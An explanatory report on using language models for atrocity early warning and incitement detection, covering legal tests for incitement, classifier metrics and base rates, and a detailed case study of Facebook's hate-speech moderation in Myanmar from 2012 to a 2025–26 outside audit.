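# Using Language Models for Atrocity Early Warning and Incitement Detection

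## What early warning and incitement detection try to do

Atrocity early warning means estimating where large-scale violence against civilians may begin, early enough for someone to act. Incitement detection means finding speech that pushes an audience towards discrimination, hostility or violence against a group. Inflammatory speech tends to rise before outbreaks of mass violence, so analysts watch it as one warning sign among several. Governments, the United Nations, social media companies and human rights groups all do this work. Much of it involves reading posts, broadcast transcripts, news reports and testimony, often in languages that few outsiders know. Some of these organisations now try to use language models for part of this reading. Language models are systems that learn from large amounts of text and can then classify, summarise and write it.

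### Mass killing and atrocity crimes

A forecast needs an outcome that someone can check afterwards. The Early Warning Project, a forecasting programme at the US Holocaust Memorial Museum, forecasts mass killings. It counts a mass killing when the deliberate actions of an armed group within a country kill at least 1,000 noncombatant civilians there within a year or less, and the killers target those civilians as members of a group. The armed group may be an army, a rebel force or a militia. Besides shooting, deliberate actions include forced starvation, forced relocation and the destruction of medical supplies, if the perpetrators could reasonably have expected widespread death. The victims may share an ethnicity, religion, political party, class or profession, or only a home region.

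Genocide overlaps only partly with mass killing. International law defines it as certain acts committed with intent to destroy, in whole or in part, a national, ethnic, racial or religious group as such. The definition does not protect political parties or social classes, but it does include some acts that kill nobody, such as preventing births within a group or forcibly transferring its children. Because the legal definition depends on the perpetrators' intentions, the Early Warning Project does not forecast genocide specifically.

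Crimes against humanity are acts such as murder, deportation, torture and persecution when they form part of a widespread or systematic attack on civilians. War crimes are serious violations of the laws of war. The UN calls these two categories and genocide atrocity crimes. None of the three has a threshold of 1,000 deaths, which matters when judging claims that a system "predicted" an atrocity. An army that drives a minority across a border while killing few people may commit a crime against humanity, and a forecaster who gave a low probability of mass killing in that country would still have been right.

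### Hate speech, incitement and dangerous speech

Hate speech is expression that attacks people for a protected characteristic such as ethnicity or religion, but it has no agreed legal definition. The Dangerous Speech Project, a research group founded by Susan Benesch, compares the laws of Norway and South Africa. Norway's penal code has a short list of traits such as skin colour, religion and homosexuality, while South African law extends to pregnancy, marital status, conscience and language. Most countries have no offence of hate speech and instead punish related acts such as incitement to hatred.

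Incitement is speech that urges or is likely to cause discrimination, hostility or violence against a group. Dangerous speech, Benesch's term, is any expression that can make its audience more likely to attack members of another group or to condone such attacks. The definition includes condoning because even in very large massacres only a small share of people do the killing, while many more around them approve. It covers only physical violence, so speech that leads only to discrimination can be incitement without being dangerous speech. Dangerous speech also doesn't have to be hateful, since much of it works through fear, and frightened people pass it on without malice.

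Whether a sentence is hate speech, incitement or neither depends on who says it, to whom, and in what circumstances. An invented example is "The river people must be gone before the rains," where the river people are an ethnic minority. A flood officer who writes this to a rescue team is planning an evacuation. If a drunk shouts it at a river family in a peaceful market town where nobody listens to him, it is hate speech because it attacks them for their ethnicity, but it is unlikely to move anyone to violence. If a militia commander posts it to armed followers in a district where their group fought the river people last year, and the rains are a week away, it is both incitement to violence and dangerous speech.

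A shopkeeper might forward the same words to nervous neighbours because she believes a false rumour that the river people are about to attack. Even if she hates nobody and wants no violence, her message could make an assault on them look like self-defence. A court would probably not convict her of incitement, but an analyst trying to prevent a massacre would still want to know about the message. The US Holocaust Memorial Museum's *Defusing Hate* (2016), a guide to countering such speech, uses a rumour of this kind to show that speech may be dangerous without any intent to cause violence.

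### What international law protects and prohibits

Most of the legal vocabulary comes from two treaties. The 1948 Genocide Convention, which the UN reissued for the treaty's 75th anniversary as *Convention on the Prevention and Punishment of the Crime of Genocide* (2023), makes "direct and public incitement to commit genocide" punishable. Article III lists this separately from genocide itself, conspiracy, attempt and complicity. Article IV extends punishment to rulers, public officials and private individuals.

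The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights covers a much wider range of speech. The ACE Project, an online reference work on elections, describes international standards on hate speech as a balance between two of the Covenant's articles. Article 19 guarantees freedom of expression but lets states restrict it on certain grounds, including the rights of others, public order and national security. Any restriction must be provided for by law, necessary, and proportionate to the harm. Under Article 20(2), states must ban the advocacy of hatred on grounds of nationality, race or religion when it incites people to discrimination, hostility or violence. The UN Human Rights Committee, which monitors the Covenant, said in *General Comment No. 11* that states must pass laws to this effect and that the required bans are fully compatible with free expression.

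The result is three tiers of speech. States must prohibit the first, may restrict the second if the restriction passes the tests, and must leave the third alone, however offensive it is. Some researchers group the first two tiers together as "actionable" hate speech. *Special considerations for hate speech*, guidance from the UN refugee agency (UNHCR), gives aid workers a similar scale. They sort an incident into a top, intermediate or bottom level of severity so that they can choose a response without a full legal analysis.

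OHCHR's *Report of the United Nations High Commissioner for Human Rights* (2013), compiled from expert workshops, describes a pattern that "seems to be pervasive", in which prosecutors do not pursue real incitement while authorities use vague incitement laws to persecute minorities. A government could misuse a good detection tool in the same way, and high accuracy would make the problem worse.

### The Rabat test and the dangerous speech framework

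The same workshops produced the most widely used test for incitement. In October 2012, in Rabat, Morocco, the some 45 experts who took part adopted a plan of action with six factors for deciding whether a statement is serious enough to be a crime. The bar is deliberately high because limits on speech are supposed to be exceptions. Faith4Rights' *Threshold test* (2022), a one-page summary from a UN-backed project on religion and human rights, states that a statement must meet all six before it amounts to a criminal offence.

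Intent is the strictest of the six criteria. OHCHR notes that negligence and recklessness are not enough, since Article 20 concerns "advocacy" and "incitement" rather than the mere circulation of material. The likelihood criterion is more permissive. It doesn't require that anyone acted on the speech, because the crime of incitement is complete before any violence occurs. But a court must find a reasonable probability that the speech would succeed in bringing about action against the group, and that the causal link would be fairly direct.

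Benesch's framework has five elements: the message, the audience, the context, the speaker and the medium. Its purpose differs from that of the Rabat test, since the Dangerous Speech Project does not want dangerous speech criminalised. Its logic also differs, because it treats danger as a matter of degree and does not include intent as an element. Only an inflammatory message and a susceptible audience are always necessary, so an anonymous leaflet can be dangerous.

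For the message, the project has identified five recurring patterns that it calls hallmarks:

- dehumanisation, such as describing people as vermin or disease
- "accusation in a mirror", which attributes to the victims the violence that the speaker's own side is planning
- the claim that a group threatens the purity or integrity of one's own
- the claim that its members attack women and girls
- the charge that insufficiently hostile members of one's own group are traitors

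Every example of dangerous speech the project has collected contains at least one hallmark, but a hallmark alone does not make a message dangerous. Some messages with hallmarks never mention the targeted group. A speaker may only denounce traitors, for example, and a filter that looks for attacks on a minority will miss such messages. Other messages use ordinary words. Around the 2007 election in Kenya, members of one ethnic group called another *madoadoa*, or "spots", which had to be removed, and radio broadcasts urged listeners to "clear the weeds". The project concludes that nobody can draw up a list of dangerous words.

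The table below lines up the two frameworks and adds where an assessor would have to look for the answer.

| Rabat factor | What the assessor asks | Nearest element in Benesch's framework | Where the answer lies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Context | What was the social and political situation when the speech spread? | Context | Outside the post |
| Speaker | What standing does the speaker have with this audience? | Speaker | Mostly outside the post |
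| Intent | Did the speaker mean to turn the audience against the group? | None | Partly in the post |
| Content and form | How direct and provocative is it, and what style and arguments does it use? | Message | In the post |
| Extent | How public was it, how far did it travel, and could the audience act on it? | Medium | Outside the post |
| Likelihood | How probable was it that the speech would lead to action? | Audience | Outside the post |

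Only one of the six rows depends mainly on the words of the post, and this is the central difficulty for automated detection. The flood officer and the militia commander wrote the same sentence, so a system given only that sentence has no basis for classifying the two posts differently, however well it processes language. A language model can do better if its training covered the country's history and politics, or if someone adds the speaker, date, place and audience to its instructions. Even human analysts can only make "an educated, systematic guess", according to the Dangerous Speech Project.

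Text is also hardest to interpret in the period when a warning would be most useful. Months or years before violence, speech is more often coded and ambiguous, whereas just before violence it tends to be plain and often calls for attacks outright. After the 1994 genocide in Rwanda, an international tribunal tried two executives of the radio station RTLM and a newspaper editor, and the trial judges convicted all three of incitement to genocide. Much of that trial dealt with ambiguous language. One witness said the station had spread petrol through the country "little by little" over the year it was on air.

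### From collecting posts to raising an alert

The work is a chain of five steps: collecting material, classifying it, recording events, forecasting, and warning. No single organisation does all five, and each step uses the output of others.

Local monitoring groups do much of the collecting because they know which radio stations, pages and speakers matter, while platforms hold the posts. A language model can help by translating material, transcribing audio with speech recognition, and filtering out what is irrelevant. In *Generative AI, Mass Atrocities, and Atrocity Prevention* (2025), the Sudikoff Interdisciplinary Seminar on Genocide Prevention expects generative AI to help early warning and crisis response, but also to produce persuasive incitement and misinformation at scale. Collectors then have the extra work of sorting this material from real speech.

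A classifier is a model that assigns each text one of a fixed set of labels. Platforms run classifiers on enormous numbers of posts to remove them, limit their spread or send them to a human moderator. Facebook's failure to do this in Myanmar is the best-known case. Human rights groups classify far smaller collections, usually to document a trend. A general-purpose language model can classify texts from a written definition, without a large set of labelled examples, and can generate reasons for its answer.

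Event recording turns reports of violence into structured records of who did what to whom, where and when, known as event data. The main global source is ACLED, an independent organisation that tracks political violence and protest worldwide. Its researchers read news and local reports and code each incident. A language model can extract the same fields from a report, or identify when two reports describe the same attack.

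VIEWS, a forecasting project run by researchers at Uppsala University and the Peace Research Institute Oslo, predicts deaths in armed conflict month by month. The Early Warning Project instead uses a statistical model to rank more than 160 countries each year by their risk of a new mass killing. Its *About the Statistical Risk Assessment* describes the ranking as a starting point for discussion and further analysis. The project also collects probability judgements from the public. A language model could act as one more forecaster, or could gather evidence for a human one.

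Forecasters depend on the people who record events, both to make forecasts and to check them. For the year to September 2018, the Early Warning Project asked the public whether an armed group would systematically kill 1,000 or more civilians in each of 17 high-risk countries. Samuels explains in *Early Warning Project Question Resolutions* that staff determined the answers by looking first at public datasets such as ACLED and Iraq Body Count. If the records of a remote district are sparse, a killing there can be left out of both the forecast and its scoring.

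The UN Office on Genocide Prevention and the Responsibility to Protect is one of the bodies responsible for warning of atrocities. Its 2014 Framework of Analysis for Atrocity Crimes lists 14 risk factors, each with a set of indicators. Eight of the factors are common to all atrocity crimes, and the other six are each specific to one crime. The indicators include propaganda and inflammatory language. A language model could search incoming reports for evidence on each indicator and draft an assessment.

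It is unclear how much monitoring speech improves atrocity forecasts. In *Technological Change and the UN Framework of Analysis for Atrocity Crimes*, D'Alessandra and Gildea recommend using technology to track inflammatory rhetoric by political leaders and online, and call dehumanising speech "a potential predictor" of atrocities. They also warn researchers about false positives and about mistaking correlations in aggregate data for an understanding of local conditions. The Dangerous Speech Project regards a rise in dangerous speech as a possible early warning indicator, but accepts that one can rarely know whether speech caused violence. A classifier that labels individual posts accurately could therefore add little to a forecast for a country.

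### Precision, recall, F1 and base rates

Most published tests of classifiers report the same few measures. Suppose a classifier processes 10,000 posts, 100 of which human experts judge to be incitement.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incitement | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Not incitement | 90 | 9,810 | 9,900 |
| Total | 170 | 9,830 | 10,000 |

Precision is the share of flagged items that are correct, here 80 of 170, or 0.47. Recall is the share of true items that the classifier flags, here 80 of 100, or 0.80. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, which is twice their product divided by their sum. It runs from 0 to 1 and is 0.59 in this case. When a test has several categories, researchers often compute F1 for each and take the plain average, called macro-F1, so that a rare category counts as much as a common one.

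F1 gives precision and recall equal weight, but the people using a classifier may care more about one than the other. A monitoring group whose staff read every flagged post can tolerate many false alarms if the tool misses little, while a platform that deletes posts automatically needs high precision because each false alarm removes a post that wasn't incitement.

Accuracy, the share of all decisions that are correct, is close to useless for this work. The classifier in the table is correct on 98.9% of the posts, but a program that flags nothing would be correct on 99%.

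The reason is the base rate, which is how common the target category is in the material searched. In the table it is 1%. It is far higher in many research datasets because their makers gather extra examples of the rare category, which inflates the scores. If the same classifier, with the same error rates, were tested on 100 posts of incitement and 100 harmless ones, it would still catch 80 but would raise only about one false alarm. Its precision would be 0.99 and its F1 0.88.

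Forecasting has the same problem, with far fewer cases to learn from. According to the Early Warning Project's *Countries at Risk for Intrastate Mass Killing 2024–25*, a new mass killing begins in one or two countries a year on average. The list has more than 160 countries, so the base rate is about 1%. A forecaster who answered "no" for every country every year would be right about 99% of the time but would never give a warning.

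All of these measures also treat the experts' labels as correct. If the experts saw only the text of the posts, they too had to guess who was speaking, to whom and when, and a high score means the classifier makes the same guesses.

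## How Facebook's moderation performed in Myanmar

In August 2017 Myanmar's security forces began a campaign against the Rohingya, a mostly Muslim minority in the western state of Rakhine. They killed thousands of people, burned down hundreds of villages and drove more than 700,000 Rohingya into Bangladesh, as Amnesty International recounts in *The Social Atrocity* (2022). In 2018 a UN fact-finding mission called for senior commanders to be investigated and prosecuted for genocide, crimes against humanity and war crimes, and described the role of social media in the atrocities as "significant". Facebook was the main social media platform in Myanmar. When the campaign began, outsiders had been warning the company (renamed Meta in 2021) for almost four years.

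### Warnings before the violence

Myanmar came online fast. In 2012 only 1.1% of the population used the internet. After the government opened the phone market in 2013, the price of a SIM card fell from more than $200 to as little as $2, and phone companies let customers use Facebook without paying for data. *Why Facebook is losing the war on hate speech in Myanmar* (2018), a Reuters investigation based on interviews with former moderators and activists and on messages from Facebook staff, reported that many people used no other site. Anti-Muslim groups were early users. Around the time of riots in June 2012 that killed at least 80 people, Buddhist nationalists set up a page called the "Kalar Beheading Gang", using a slur for Rohingya and other Muslims. The UN mission later counted more than 150 public accounts, pages and groups that regularly spread hate speech against Muslims or Rohingya.

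In November 2013 Aela Callan, an Australian filmmaker studying online hate speech in Myanmar, met a Facebook vice-president. He referred her to staff who worked on expanding internet access and on relations with civil society. She told Reuters that none of them could deal with the actual problem. Over the following year Matt Schissler, a researcher, described fake accounts and false rumours to Facebook officials in several calls. He and other activists supplied specific examples, and Facebook took down one page whose name included a promise to "genocide all of the Muslims".

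In July 2014, a false story about a rape spread on Facebook and elsewhere, and two men, one Buddhist and one Muslim, died in the riots that followed in Mandalay. These were the first deaths that many people linked to a particular post. The government briefly blocked Facebook. A consultant, Chris Tun, then helped arrange meetings at which the company agreed to act on false stories that officials emailed to it. He soon found that its staff couldn't read the stories, and he told Reuters, "We had to translate it into English for them."

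In March and May 2015, Schissler and David Madden, who had founded a technology hub in Yangon, each gave a talk at Facebook's headquarters about anti-Muslim hatred on the platform. Madden said the company could not have had a clearer warning. People familiar with these discussions told Time that they had raised the problem of fake accounts as early as 2015, three years before Facebook removed the military's hidden pages.

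One of Facebook's responses to hate speech may have helped spread it. The company supported a local peace campaign called Panzagar, or "flower speech", by releasing stickers that users could post under hateful messages. An activist in the campaign told Amnesty International that the ranking software counted each sticker as a sign that people were enjoying the post, and so showed the post to more people.

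### Reviewers and user reports

Facebook depended on users to report hate speech, but in those years its reporting menus were in English, which most people in Myanmar do not speak. A report in Burmese then had to reach someone who could read it, and before 2015 most reviewers of posts from Myanmar spoke English. One former moderator in Manila recalled marking such posts "I don't know the language" and leaving them for Facebook to sort out.

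The table shows how many Burmese speakers reviewed content. The figures up to June 2018 come mostly from Reuters, and the November 2018 figure comes from Facebook.

| Date | Burmese-speaking reviewers | Facebook users in Myanmar | Users per reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 1 | No figure | |
| 2015 | About 4 | 7.3 million | About 1.8 million |
| 2017 | Undisclosed | No figure | |
| June 2018 | About 60 | 18 to 20 million | 300,000 or more |
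| November 2018 | 99 | 18 to 20 million | About 200,000 |

Meta has never published the number of Burmese-speaking reviewers it had during the 2017 atrocities, so the most important row in the table is empty. In *The Role of Social Media in Fomenting Violence*, Rio connects the increase from two reviewers to four in 2015 with that year's election. She counts the lack of human moderators and the lack of automated detection as separate failures.

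Most of the reviewers worked for a contractor, Accenture, first in Manila and later in Kuala Lumpur. Former moderators told Reuters that they often judged 1,000 or more items a day, sometimes in a few seconds each, and that they were trained to leave a post up when in doubt. Facebook disputed that it set any quota. The moderators worked through a queue of mostly user-reported posts and did not search for hate speech themselves.

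Reports also failed because the system treated a post's photo and text separately. One widely shared post showed a photo of an aid worker in Rakhine, with text above it calling him a traitor to the nation. An activist reported it, and Facebook answered that the photo did not break its rules. After six weeks of complaints, an employee explained that the activist had reported the photo, so nobody had considered the text.

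### Why software struggled with Burmese

It is unclear how much automated detection Facebook used for Burmese before 2018, but the company's own figures suggest it used very little. In the last quarter of 2017, while the military's campaign was still under way, Facebook found only 13% of the hate speech it removed in Myanmar before anyone reported it.

The way phones stored Burmese text made moderation harder. Computers store each character as a number, and Unicode is the international standard that fixes which number stands for which character. Most phones in Myanmar used an older system called Zawgyi. *Update on Myanmar*, a statement Su wrote for Facebook in August 2018, put the share at over 90%. Zawgyi reuses many of Unicode's numbers for different characters or parts of characters, and it often allows several ways of storing a word that looks the same on screen. A filter built to find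 a slur in Unicode can therefore miss the same slur typed on a Zawgyi phone, and a classifier trained on a mixture of the two has to learn many spellings of each word. Zawgyi users also could not properly read Facebook help pages written in Unicode, which further reduced the number of reports.

Machine translation was not a reliable substitute for people who could read Burmese, because it could fail badly even on short, explicit sentences. Reuters used Facebook's translation feature on a Burmese post from August 2017 that urged readers to kill every *kalar* they saw in Myanmar. The feature translated it as "I shouldn't have a rainbow in Myanmar." Facebook replied that it used a different system to detect hate speech, so the example doesn't measure detection directly.

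In 2017 Facebook began removing posts that contained *kalar*, but this also removed harmless posts, because the same syllables occur in ordinary Burmese words such as the one for chickpea. Rio criticises this kind of moderation for ignoring linguistic context at the expense of free expression. The ban also did nothing about hateful posts that avoided the word.

Volunteers did some of the detection that Facebook credited to its systems. In a 2018 interview, its founder, Mark Zuckerberg, said the company's systems had caught inflammatory messages circulating in Myanmar in September 2017. Six Myanmar organisations that had reported the messages wrote to him: "We believe your system, in this case, was us." Zuckerberg apologised.

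### The military's hidden pages

The most detailed evidence of what Facebook missed in 2017 comes from the Independent Investigative Mechanism for Myanmar, a UN body that collects evidence for prosecutions. Its investigators analysed everything that 43 Facebook pages posted between July and December 2017. This period covers the military's campaign, which followed attacks by Rohingya militants on 25 August, and the 55 days before those attacks. *Myanmar army behind Facebook pages spewing hate speech* (AFP, 2024) reports that the investigators found 10,485 items that met their definition of hate speech. Many presented the Rohingya as a violent threat to the country or to its racial purity, two of the patterns that the Dangerous Speech Project calls hallmarks of dangerous speech. The head of the mechanism told the press that one post drew more than 200 comments calling for people to shoot, kill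 or permanently expel Rohingya (Koumjian, 2024, *Reports on Myanmar Military’s Anti-Rohingya hate Speech Campaign*).

Most of the pages had no visible connection to the army, and some offered celebrity news and popular culture. AFP reported that 30 of the 37 pages without a visible connection carried hate speech. The investigators linked the pages through their shared creators, administrators and editors. The pages also posted identical material, sometimes within minutes of each other, and often used the same internet addresses as the military. *Anti-Rohingya Hate Speech on Facebook* (2024), the summary published by the Independent Investigative Mechanism for Myanmar, concludes that the pages formed a single network with clear ties to the military.

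Finding these links requires no knowledge of Burmese. A classifier that judged each post by its words might have caught some of the 10,485 items, but it would have treated them as the separate opinions of dozens of pages. The administrators and internet addresses showed that an army ran the pages, which bears on two factors of the Rabat test, speaker and extent. Only Facebook held those records at the time. It removed the pages in August 2018, a year after the campaign began. Of the 43 removals, 37 were for misrepresenting who ran the page, which broke Facebook's rules regardless of what the page had posted.

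The mechanism has kept several annexes secret to protect witnesses and investigations. Its summary does not give the total number of posts on the pages, so readers cannot calculate what share of them was hate speech.

### The response in 2018

Under pressure from the UN, the US Senate and the press, Facebook quickly increased its effort. It created a team for Myanmar, hired reviewers, and banned several nationalist monks and organisations. In August it removed senior military officers from the platform. Su conceded that the company had been "too slow". She also wrote that in August Facebook had found posts pointing to a credible threat of violence, removed them and alerted civil society groups.

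*An Independent Assessment of the Human Rights Impact of Facebook in Myanmar* (Warofka, 2018) reported in November that Facebook had acted on about 64,000 pieces of hate speech there in the third quarter, and had found 63% of them before any user did. The company had also begun using AI to limit the spread of violent and dehumanising comments until a person could review them. It stopped offering Zawgyi to new users and worked on software to convert text between Zawgyi and Unicode.

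The rise from 13% to 63% is a real improvement, but these figures are only the share of removed hate speech that Facebook found itself. They do not measure recall, because they exclude the hate speech the company missed. A platform could find nearly all of its removals by itself and still leave most hate speech online. In July 2019, Facebook staff estimated in an internal document, quoted by Amnesty International, that the company acted on only about 2% of the hate speech on the platform worldwide.

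In August 2018, Reuters and researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, collected more than 1,000 posts, comments, images and videos still on Facebook that attacked Rohingya or other Muslims. Almost all were in Burmese, and some had been up for as long as six years. Some called for people to be exterminated. Reuters sent Facebook a portion of the examples, and the company agreed that all of those broke its rules. Because Reuters searched specifically for such posts, its collection can't be used to estimate what proportion Facebook missed.

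Facebook also commissioned an assessment from BSR, a non-profit consultancy whose staff visited Myanmar twice and spoke to about 60 people there. Warofka relays its conclusion that before 2018 Facebook wasn't doing enough to prevent people from using the platform to incite violence. But BSR's *Human Rights Impact Assessment* (2018) has a large gap as evidence about moderation, because the consultants stated that it was not an audit and that judging how well Facebook carried out its policies was outside their task. *Human rights impact assessment in Myanmar* (2018), a commentary on the international law blog Opinio Juris, called the result "anodyne" and contrasted it with the UN mission's scrutiny of Facebook.

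Internal documents showed that Facebook still had trouble detecting hate speech and misinformation in Myanmar three years after the problems drew publicity, according to The Star's *Hate speech in Myanmar continues to thrive on Facebook* (2021).

### An outside test in 2025 and 2026

After the military took power in February 2021, many of the local groups that had monitored Facebook closed or lost funding. The best recent evidence comes from Human Rights Myanmar, which resumed the work. Its *A year of hate speech and Facebook moderation in Myanmar* (2026) covers August 2025 to July 2026. Its researchers found 612 public posts containing actionable hate speech: 301 on Telegram, 232 on Facebook and 79 on TikTok. They judged each post by the Rabat test, giving particular weight to Myanmar's recent history, and then used the Facebook posts to test the platform's moderation.

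The organisation monitored each post for one month without reporting it. It then reported every post that was still up, using ordinary accounts inside Myanmar that nobody could trace to it. If Facebook rejected a report, the organisation appealed.

| Stage | Posts removed at this stage | Removed in total | Still online |
|---|---|---|---|
| One month of watching | 132 | 132 (57%) | 100 (43%) |
| Reports | 3 | 135 (58%) | 97 (42%) |
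| Appeals | 13 | 148 (64%) | 84 (36%) |

After the reports, 97 of the 232 posts remained, so 135 must have been removed, which matches the printed 58%. The published flowchart's figure of 140 removals is an error.

Facebook accepted 3 of the 100 reports, rejected 89 and never answered the other 8. It accepted 15% of the appeals. The median time to a decision was 4 days for a report and 6.5 days for an appeal. By then, each post had been online for more than a month.

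Most rejected reports came back after 96 or 120 hours, to the hour, and most rejected appeals after 156 hours. This pattern recurred in more than 100 submissions, while acceptances came at irregular times. The researchers suspect that Facebook's system automatically rejected some reports that reached a deadline before any person or software had assessed them. They acknowledge that they cannot prove this and that batch processing or internal targets could produce the same pattern.

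#### What kinds of posts the researchers found

A post could belong to more than one category, and almost two-thirds did.

| Category | Share of the 232 posts | Still online at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Slurs and mockery of identity | 75% | 32% |
| Collective guilt, such as calling a whole group terrorists | 61% | 39% |
| Fabricated events, quotes or context | 22% | 42% |
| Dehumanisation | 14% | 25% |
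| Sexualised or gender-based humiliation | 5% | 50% |
| Incitement to imminent physical harm | 1% | 100% |

More than half of the posts targeted the Rohingya, and a third targeted Muslims in general. Few called for violence, so a filter for threats would have missed nearly all of them, including the posts that portrayed a minority as criminals or cited attacks that never happened.

Facebook left up every post in the incitement category, but that category made up only 1% of the 232 posts, or two or three posts. The difference between dehumanisation and fabrication is based on more posts, roughly 32 and 51. Its direction is unsurprising, because a moderator can see a comparison of people to insects in the text but has to check a fabricated event against other sources. Still, the groups are small enough that chance could explain much of the gap, and the researchers saw no clear pattern.

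Incitement was rare partly because of the method. When the researchers found a particularly dangerous post, they reported it at once and left it out of the data, because watching it for a month would have been unethical. All of the excluded posts were incitement to physical harm. The researchers say that including them would not change the order of the categories, and the next-rarest category had about 12 posts, so they probably excluded no more than ten or so. On Telegram and TikTok, 13% of the posts contained incitement. Weaker moderation may explain the difference, or the people who post there may behave differently.

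#### How far the results can be trusted

The 57% is the share of posts that became unavailable for any reason, so it doesn't measure the performance of Facebook's AI alone. Facebook shows the same notice whether its software removed the post, another user reported it, or the author deleted it. If many authors deleted their own posts, Facebook's systems removed less than 57%.

Another bias understates how much hate speech Facebook stopped. The researchers could only find posts that were visible when they looked, so they missed anything Facebook had blocked within minutes. Facebook may have stopped much more than 57% of the actionable hate speech that people tried to post in Burmese. The researchers gathered posts through keyword searches, Facebook's recommendations and tips from other organisations. They call this a purposive sample and make no claim about how common hate speech is. They also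 didn't collect harmless posts, so the test doesn't measure how often Facebook removed posts wrongly.

The 3% acceptance rate applies to posts that had already been up for a month. These were presumably harder or more disputable cases than the average hateful post, and Facebook might have been more likely to accept a fresh report of an obvious threat. Facebook may also have disagreed with some of the labels. The researchers worked from public information and often could not know who was behind an account. They expected posts that met their threshold to break Facebook's rules too, because those rules are generally broader than international law, but no outside expert checked the labels post by post.

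### Meta's policy change of January 2025

The audit began seven months after Meta changed its moderation policy worldwide. In January 2025 Zuckerberg announced that the company would allow "more speech" and make "fewer mistakes". Automated systems would focus on illegal content and the most severe violations, and Meta would rely more on user reports for less serious ones.

Human Rights Myanmar compared Meta's global figures for Facebook from the second halves of 2024 and 2025 and found that removals had fallen steeply.

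| Facebook worldwide | Second half of 2024 | Second half of 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Removals for violence and incitement | 11.5 million | 1.4 million |
| Share found before a user report | 98% | 71–81% |
| Removals for hateful conduct | 12.2 million | 2.5 million |
| Share found before a user report | 95% | 66–74% |

Engadget's *Facebook sees rise in violent content and harassment after policy changes* noted the trend in earlier figures, which showed the fewest removals for hateful content since 2018.

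Multiplying the rows gives about 0.6 million removals of hateful conduct that began with a user's report before the change, and between 0.65 and 0.85 million after it. Removals that began with Meta's own detection fell from about 11.6 million to fewer than 2 million. Almost the entire reduction therefore came from the company searching less, or acting less on what it found. This matters for Myanmar because user reports performed worst of all the parts of the system in the audit.

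Defending the change, Meta said in its *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025) that enforcement mistakes in the United States had fallen by more than 75%. When the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, linked the change to a surge in threats against US lawmakers, a Meta spokesman replied that the prevalence of hateful conduct had not increased during 2025, according to The Star's *Watchdog* (2026). Prevalence is Meta's estimate of how often rule-breaking content appears on its platforms. If it stayed level while removals fell by four-fifths, many of the posts Meta used to remove may have been taken down by mistake or seen by hardly anyone.

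That argument has some force for Facebook as a whole, but global averages are almost useless for judging Myanmar. In 2018 the country had about 20 million of Facebook's 2.2 billion users, less than 1%. If hate speech doubled there and stayed constant everywhere else, the worldwide figure would barely change. Meta published figures for Myanmar in 2018, when BSR urged it to, but now reports enforcement only globally.

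Meta's accuracy figures also depend heavily on what it counts. Its *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) puts wrongful removals at less than 0.1% of all content produced in a quarter. Since nearly all content is harmless, this number would be tiny even if the moderation were careless. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) gives a more informative figure, a precision of about 91% for enforcement on Facebook. Meta does not publish the corresponding recall.

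Human Rights Myanmar does not blame the policy change for what it observed, because it has no comparable test from before January 2025 to show whether 57% was a decline. It also criticises Meta for moving from quarterly to half-yearly reports without a clear explanation, though Meta said in *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) that it wanted to match the timetable of the European Union's reporting rules.

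In March 2026, Meta announced that it was starting to deploy more advanced AI systems for enforcement, and it later credited large language models with reducing nudity on Facebook. It has published no results for hate speech in Burmese, and the audit ended only four months after the announcement.

### The dispute over causation

The original findings were more guarded than the many accounts that treat it as settled that Facebook helped cause the genocide. The UN mission called the role of social media significant, but it also asked for an independent and thorough examination of how far posts had led to real violence. BSR wrote only that "posts have been linked to offline violence". Human Rights Myanmar says the UN investigative mechanism concluded that Facebook played an important role in spreading hatred, but the mechanism's own summary concerns what the military did on Facebook.

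Amnesty International makes the strongest claim, that Meta "substantially contributed" to the abuses. It focuses more on how Facebook ranked posts than on how slowly it removed them. It argues that Facebook's software showed inflammatory posts to more people because they attracted attention, which earned the company money. Amnesty draws on internal documents that Frances Haugen, a former employee, disclosed in 2021. In a 2016 document, staff wrote that the company's recommendation systems "grow the problem" of extremism. In a 2019 document, an employee wrote that there was compelling evidence that features such as recommendations were a significant part of why hate speech flourished on the platform.

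These documents are good evidence that Facebook amplified hateful material and that its staff knew, but weaker evidence that this contributed to the killings. Security forces carried out the 2017 campaign, and an army can attack villages without winning public support on Facebook first. Posts could still have contributed by leading civilians to join in, approve or keep silent, but measuring that would require data on who saw what, which Meta has not released. Human Rights Myanmar tried to measure amplification but gave up after months because the data were too unreliable. Meta declined to answer Amnesty's questions about its precautions before 2017, citing lawsuits.

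Schissler (2024), who warned Facebook in 2014 and 2015, argues in *Beyond Hate Speech and Misinformation* that both sides frame the question too narrowly, because nearly all analyses look only at content about the Rohingya. He thinks hateful posts about the victims deserve action whether or not they cause violence. But he argues that a study of causes must also examine what genocide research calls "in-group policing", the pressure perpetrators put on members of the majority to support the persecution or at least not oppose it. His evidence, which comes from public sources and his own work in Myanmar in the five years before the attacks of 2016–17, shows that this pressure existed but does not measure its effect.

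Some of the examples that activists brought to Facebook fit his description. The post about the aid worker attacked him as a traitor. Madden's 2015 talk included a doctored picture of Aung San Suu Kyi, the country's Buddhist de facto leader, in a Muslim headscarf, which implied that she sympathised with Muslims. Neither has to mention the Rohingya to be effective, so a filter for attacks on minorities would miss both. Human Rights Myanmar's searches would probably have missed them too, because those searches started from protected characteristics.

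### Which failures better detection could fix

A system that reads Burmese well would have helped greatly with the most blatant material. Reuters found posts that openly called for murder and had been online for months or years. Anyone who could read them would have known that they broke the rules. Such a system could also handle both text encodings, recognize when a slur was only part of the word for chickpea, and consider a photograph together with its caption. Facebook would have depended less on users, who had to report posts through an English menu.

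Detecting the military's pages required a different method, based on who ran them and from where. Facebook had the data to do this in 2017. Posts that police the behaviour of the majority, or that rely on invented events, are harder to detect because recognising them requires knowledge of the country and that week's news.

Better detection would have helped much less with staffing. In 2018 a Facebook vice-president, Guy Rosen, wrote that the company's technology "still doesn't work that well" and that review teams had to check its output. In 2015 a better classifier would have sent more posts to about four reviewers. Unlike earlier software, a current language model could take over part of their work, but someone would still have to check its decisions in Burmese and handle appeals. If Facebook does reject reports because a deadline has passed, the cause is a shortage of reviewing capacity,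 human or automated.

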